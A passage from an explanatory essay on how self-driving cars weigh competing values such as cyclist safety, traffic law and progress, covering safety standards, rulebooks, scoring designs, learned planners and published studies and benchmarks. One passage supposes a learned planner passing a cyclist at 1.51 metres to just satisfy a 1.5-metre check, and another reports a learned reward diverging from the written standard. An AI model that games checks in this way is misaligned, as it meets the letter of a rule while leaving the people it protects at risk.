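The standard also requires traceability in both directions between a safety goal and the code and tests that serve it. "Put people outside the car first" is too vague to trace. An engineer can more easily trace "Never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of space" by pointing to the code that enforces it and to a test that would fail without that code.

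The junction car that fails to detect a pedestrian would not necessarily violate ISO 26262, since nothing has malfunctioned. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but has limited sensors, faulty assumptions or an inadequate specification. The house that would not evacuate is an example of an inadequate specification.

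UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A model-checking result could support one step in that case, but the manufacturer would have to argue separately that the model resembles real road conditions. To fill gaps in older standards, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems as a whole. None of these standards includes a ranking of values.

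Rulebooks can provide some of the specification that ISO 21448 requires. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, a 2020 workshop paper by Collin and colleagues, makes this connection. Developers cannot list the correct action for every traffic situation, but a rulebook can compare any two trajectories that its rules can score. Collin and colleagues therefore use it to describe what the path planner should do, and testers can verify and validate the planner against that description. Censi and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, so the same rulebook can assess planners of any design.

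A rulebook can show that one trajectory is better than another, but a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable. If every available trajectory hits a cyclist, a car that chooses the gentlest collision satisfies the rulebook. The manufacturer still has to show that the car rarely gets into that position.

### Comparing the four designs

Each way of handling several values makes some of this evidence easier to produce and some harder. The table assumes a finite list of candidate manoeuvres that have already been scored.

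| Design | Can an engineer trace the choice? | Does it always return a manoeuvre? | Worst-case time for the choice | What needs checking after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | To the size of each term, but often not to one reason | Yes | Short and easy to bound | Potentially every earlier choice |
| Ranking | To the rule that decided | Yes, if something settles unranked pairs | Short and easy to bound | Little if the new rule goes at the bottom, otherwise potentially every choice |
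| Constraints | To the constraint that removed each option | Only with proof that an option remains, or with a fallback | Short, plus the fallback | Whether an option still remains |
| Several reasoners and an arbiter | To recorded votes, objections or arguments | Depends on the arbiter, since vetoes can block and votes can run in a circle | Short for simple votes, possibly very long for arguments | Every reasoner affected, and the arbiter |

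With a thousand candidates and four reasoners, for instance, a vote on every pair takes about two million comparisons, which is a small and predictable load. Finding the sets of arguments that an arbiter can accept is much harder in general, because the number of possible sets doubles with every argument. A designer can limit the number of arguments or stop the search at a deadline, but then needs a rule for what the car does when the debate is unfinished.

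The effort of verifying a system again after a change matters because manufacturers update their software often. A new term in a weighted sum can overturn earlier choices, but an engineer can sometimes prove that it won't. With the first set of weights in the overtaking example, the narrow pass scores 7.2 and the other two manoeuvres score 8.5. If a new comfort term always adds less than 1.3 points, it can't change the choice of the narrow pass. This proof covers only that situation, and the totals may be much closer in another.

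A ranking offers a more general guarantee, because adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest that cars could learn thresholds such as the minimum clearance from data, and that even malicious data could not compromise safety as long as the safety rules ranked highest. That is true only if those rules include every rule that matters for safety. In their own obstacle example, clearance ranks below getting past the obstacle. If the obstacle were a cyclist and the car learned to leave half a metre, a top-ranked rule against collisions would not affect the car's behaviour until it was about to hit the cyclist.

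Adding a constraint preserves every proof that the car never does something, but it can invalidate a proof that the car always has an option. If engineers relax a constraint, the car keeps every option it had but may do things they had ruled out.

With an arbiter, a small addition can change decisions elsewhere in the system. In the earlier example, the passenger's avatar won approval for the wide pass by arguing that drivers may cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. If a developer adds an argument that the radar misjudges speed on hills, that argument defeats the exemption on every hill. The arguments for and against the pass are then deadlocked again, and the car needs a ranking that the developer may never have written.

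## How do separate values fit into a learned driving system?

The designs compared so far all assume that someone has written the values down where an engineer can read them. In many current systems, a neural network proposes the car's motion using millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number sets how much weight the car gives to not crossing a solid line. An engineer who wants to know how such a car treats cyclists has to study what went into the training or how the car drives.

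### What a network learns from

Developers train these planners in two main ways. *Imitation learning* adjusts the network until its trajectories resemble those human drivers took in recorded scenes. In *reinforcement learning*, the network drives in a simulator, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely.

One of the planners that Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues present in *RAD-LAD* (2026) illustrates how little an imitation signal can contain. The planner, called LAD, picks from a fixed list of trajectories v₁ to v_K. For each training scene, the target share y for trajectory k depends on its distance from v*, the trajectory that the human drove:

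y_k = exp(−‖v_k − v*‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖v_j − v*‖²)

This formula doesn't include harm or legality. If the human driver left a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, a trajectory that leaves 1 metre and one that leaves 2 metres get the same share, because both are half a metre off. The cyclist's safety affects the result only through what the recorded drivers did. If most of them squeezed past cyclists, the network will tend to do the same, although nobody set a weight that favours it. Whoever chose the recordings still influenced this behaviour, because leaving out the close passes would change how the car drives.

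In reinforcement learning, the developer puts the values in the reward function, which a regulator could read as easily as the weights in a planner's objective. But a planner recalculates its objective for every manoeuvre, while a trained network only tends to do what earned reward in the simulator. The reward function therefore shows what the developer intended, and the car may behave differently on roads unlike those in training.

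Other software can also apply values after the network has run, by scoring its proposals or blocking some of them. Most of the human-readable rules in current systems seem to be in this software.

### What developers have published

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts: a Driver that plans, a Simulator in which the Driver trains, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic looks for faults in safety, legal compliance, smoothness and comfort. The company prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. The Critic therefore evaluates several named values, but neither post explains how it compares an illegal manoeuvre with an uncomfortable one.

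The explicit rules are in a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. One reason for the layer is that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", as Waymo's head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has described the layer as "AI-based" and said that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, although Gravell had earlier presumed in *Waymo AI* that it was not learned. The layer may also be less independent than its description suggests, because in the 2025 account the component that generates the car's trajectories also produces signals for validating them. One misreading of the scene could therefore affect both a trajectory and its validation.

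Mobileye divides the work differently. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the driving policy comes from self-play, in which simulated road users interact on real road layouts for billions of hours. A slower vision-language model, which uses a language model to interpret images, advises the planner but does not output trajectories. A fast system "governed by formal safety layers" handles safety-critical control. These layers are probably RSS, the company's model of safe distances and blame. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* names RSS as Mobileye's method for handling planning errors, but the 2026 account does not.

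Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the slow model's advice can make the car drive more cautiously, avoid overtaking or prefer to give way. This advice changes the planner's priorities, which is the closest thing in these accounts to a ranking of values that changes with the situation. Mobileye says the slow system's decisions don't affect safety, which is true if safety means not colliding. But advice against overtaking can still shift risk from the occupants to people outside the car, as a veto on the wide pass can.

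For driver assistance, the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses two parallel systems from the chip company NVIDIA, which Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes as an end-to-end AI system and a "classical safety stack". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator". Neither account explains how the car resolves a disagreement between the two systems, or whether the evaluator decides which one prevails.

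| Developer | Documented | Inferred or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Learned Driver and Critic; a partly learned layer checks physical limits and traffic law | How the Critic weighs its criteria; how far the check is independent |
| Mobileye | Policy learned by self-play; slow model advises; formal safety layers | That the layers are still RSS; how advice changes the priorities |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end system beside a classical safety stack | Which system prevails, and by what rule |

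All of this comes from companies with products to sell or from reports of what their executives said. It is good evidence that explicit checks remain in these systems, but none of the accounts ranks the cyclist's safety, the passengers' safety, the law and progress.

### Separate rewards and two raters

A developer can compute and log a separate reward for each value, then add the rewards together for training. The separation usually ends there, because training on the total leaves no part of the network that corresponds to a single value, such as obeying the law.

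Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a small network for crashes that braking cannot prevent. It chooses between holding course, swerving left and swerving right, and its reward has three terms:

R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

R_base encodes basic safety constraints, and R_learned comes from human ratings. R_explicit can encode a moral theory directly, but it is off by default because its weight, λ, is set to zero.

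Two raters from a college population, neither with training in ethical theory, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model converted their choices into scores, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

If raters choose A over B nine times in ten, the model should learn a gap of about 2.2 between the two scores.

Separately from the ratings, the team wrote a codebook that gives the correct action under each theory in 200 crash scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which means holding course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is to hold course in all 200.

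The codebook treats holding course as a universal duty, however many people are in each path, so a program that ignored the scenario and always held course would get every Kantian answer right. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the Kantian condition only to confirm that their training software works. Unlike the codebook, their optional Kantian reward term does not always favour holding course, because it deducts 100 points for a swerve that hits someone but nothing for a swerve into empty space.

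The utilitarian agent matched the codebook in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although always swerving left would have been right in half of them. When the team removed the ratings from training, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues report that the raters favoured self-sacrifice or inaction over steering harm towards someone else, even when steering would have reduced casualties. The ratings carried more than twice the weight of the basic reward, so the agent learned to favour what the raters liked. It chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties in about half the scenarios. Developers could still call this agent utilitarian, even though most of its reward came from people whose judgments were not utilitarian.

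The explanation is plausible but poorly supported. The team acknowledges that with only two raters, one person's habits could account for much of the result, and the paper does not tally the raters' choices. A dislike of redirecting harm does not explain why the agent stopped swerving left but still swerved right. According to the text, the model did not fail, but according to one graph's caption, it overfit to noise in the ratings. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%, so that figure must come from some other measurement.

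The test was also very different from real driving. The network made one decision per scenario from a list of 40 numbers, which included how many pedestrians each action would endanger. The team disabled braking and accelerating, and used an image from a driving simulator only as an illustration. The test involved no moving car, real or simulated, and no reactions from other road users.

The codebook did prove useful as a check. During training, the learned reward levelled off while results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse. The team would have missed this if they had watched only the learned reward, but they had also kept a written standard outside the training. Developers can use a written rule to detect such a change even if the rule never controls the car.

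### A score for each rule

Other systems keep the values apart when they compare finished proposals. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues set out to improve, scores each candidate with a formula of this form:

score = collision × road area × minimum progress × (weighted sum of five other scores)

If a candidate scores zero on any of the first three factors, its total is zero, so comfort can't make up for a crash. The five scores in the brackets are time to collision, driving direction, speed compliance, progress and comfort. These can offset one another, so a car could make enough progress to make up for some speeding.

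An engineer can log all eight numbers for every candidate and see which number eliminated the wide pass. A designer could replace the formula with a ranking. Either way, if a network produces the scores, an output labelled "clearance" is only the network's estimate of clearance, and it may be wrong in the same scenes where the network's trajectories are wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues' rule-based planner, RAD, changes this design in three ways. It considers more candidates, including some in neighbouring and oncoming lanes. It adds a term that rewards ending up closer to the destination. In the printed formula, the collision factor does not multiply this term, so enough progress towards the destination could in principle offset a crash, although the chosen weight may prevent that. RAD also reduces the penalties for driving in the wrong direction and leaving the permitted road area when it detects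 a blockage.

The last change is an explicit rule, which engineers can read and test, for when the car may depart from the law. Whether the car passes the cyclist then depends largely on how the software defines a blockage. Counting a slow cyclist as one makes the wide pass much more attractive, while counting only stationary objects gives the car more reason to stay behind.

LAD, the other planner, uses a small language model that receives a map and a list of nearby objects rather than camera images. The combined system, RAD-LAD, adds LAD's trajectory and shifted versions of it to the rule-based candidates, and a rule-based scorer chooses among them. Ghosh and colleagues tested the planners in simulation on ordinary scenes (Val14), scenes chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them (Test14-Hard), and scenes with added obstacles and traffic (InterPlan). Higher scores are better.

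| Planner | Val14 | Test14-Hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD (rules) | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
| LAD (language model) | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD (both) | 92.35 | 81.36 | 74 |

Most of the improvement comes from the better rules, although Ghosh and colleagues present rules and language as complementary. Adding the language model raises RAD's score by 2 points on InterPlan and by less than 1 point on the other two tests. These scores mix safety, progress and comfort, so we can't tell from them whether the language model made the car more considerate of anyone.

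LAD can produce text with its plan, which the team describes as interpretable reasoning. A plan takes 43 milliseconds without text and 102 with up to ten tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text follows a template that includes the type of situation and the action, such as turning left at a pick-up zone, but not whose interests received lower priority. In the combined system, the text may describe the wrong manoeuvre, because it accompanies LAD's proposal and the scorer may choose a different one.

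### Rules applied after the network

A check on the network's output records which trajectories it blocked and under which rule, but not how the network chooses among the trajectories it allows. If a legal check blocks the wide pass, the network's learned preference still determines whether the car follows the cyclist or takes the narrow pass. A drop in blocked trajectories over time may mean that the network has learned to give cyclists space, or only that it has learned to pass at 1.51 metres when the check requires 1.5.

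*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules change a planner's behaviour. It includes automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and 5,800 simulated test scenes of 29 types, each aimed at one rule. In the route scenes, for example, the shortest way to the destination is illegal and a longer legal one exists, so the law conflicts with progress. A planner succeeds if it both obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

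The team tested 17 planners. The eight standard ones succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, averaged over the scene types. The same eight reached 64.3% to 80.0% when explicit rules overrode them near a sign, for instance by braking hard before a stop line. For the last planner, the team took PlanT-2, a network trained by imitation, and trained it further on successful drives by the rule-constrained planners. The table gives PlanT-2's success rates in per cent.

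| Version of PlanT-2 | Right of way | Speed | Obstacles | Route | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| With explicit rules | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| After further training | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |

The low scores are limited evidence against the standard planners, because none of the eight had explicit access to the rules and five are versions of a simple car-following formula that learns nothing. A planner that receives no information about a no-entry sign can't be expected to obey it. But the scores do show that ordinary measures of driving can miss such failures. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, reached its destination in 73.7% of scenes but succeeded by the stricter measure in only 2.9%.

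Further training gave PlanT-2 a better overall score than explicit rules did, so the results don't show that explicit rules are always better than learned ones. But on right of way, where a violation endangers pedestrians and other drivers, the version with explicit rules was 25 points better. Someone who puts people outside the car first could reasonably prefer that version despite its lower overall score.

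Behavioural tests can partly make up for the inability to read a rule inside the network. Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' identities from the retrained PlanT-2 in 580 scenes, and its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it was responding to the signs. It obeyed the target sign in 96.6% of all test scenes, and most of its remaining failures were crashes or wrong turns, but it obeyed the rule only about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts.

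The benchmark supplies the signs as data, so it doesn't test whether a camera would detect them. It also tests one rule at a time. A planner could do well on every sign and still handle the cyclist badly, because in that case a legal rule and people's safety favour different manoeuvres.

### When the best manoeuvre is not on the list

A scoring formula, a ranking and a check all work on trajectories that another component has proposed. Suppose a network learned from drivers who rarely crossed solid lines, and it proposes following the cyclist and several versions of the narrow pass. A selector that puts people outside the car first will choose to follow, at 2 points of harm, because the network did not propose the wide pass, at 1 point. If every proposal is a narrow pass, the selector will choose one of those, at about 6 points. The log will correctly record that the car chose the proposed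 option with the least harm to people outside, even though the wide pass would have scored lower.

PDM-Closed, for example, scored 15 candidates at every step, but all of them followed a path that it had fixed at the start. If an obstacle blocked that path, the planner could not change lanes, whatever weights its designers chose. Ghosh and colleagues argue that many supposedly hard test scenes were hard only because the planner lacked abilities such as changing lanes. RAD's improvement came partly from its extra candidates and partly from its new scoring terms. On a separate set of InterPlan scenes, the destination term and the relaxed penalties raised its score from 84.31 to 92.99.

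Generating more proposals is an inefficient way to get a wide pass. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of being one, a set of 20 will contain none about 67% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% takes 228 proposals, each of which needs its own risk estimate. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a network that wrongly detects a barrier along the centre line may never propose crossing it.

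A more reliable remedy is to add candidates from another source. An engineer can write a short program that always proposes following, stopping and a wide pass, so the selector can compare them even when the network leaves them out. RAD also adds a list of trajectories from recorded human driving, but manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings may be missing from that list too.

Developers can check after a drive for options the car failed to propose. A slower planner can search the same scene for a trajectory that ranks higher than the chosen one, as Xiao and colleagues suggested for testing cars against a ranking. The car has to store every proposal, not only the winner. If the wide pass was proposed but lost, developers should examine the scores or the order of the values. If it was never proposed, reordering the values would make no difference, so they have to change the training data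 or add the candidate by hand.
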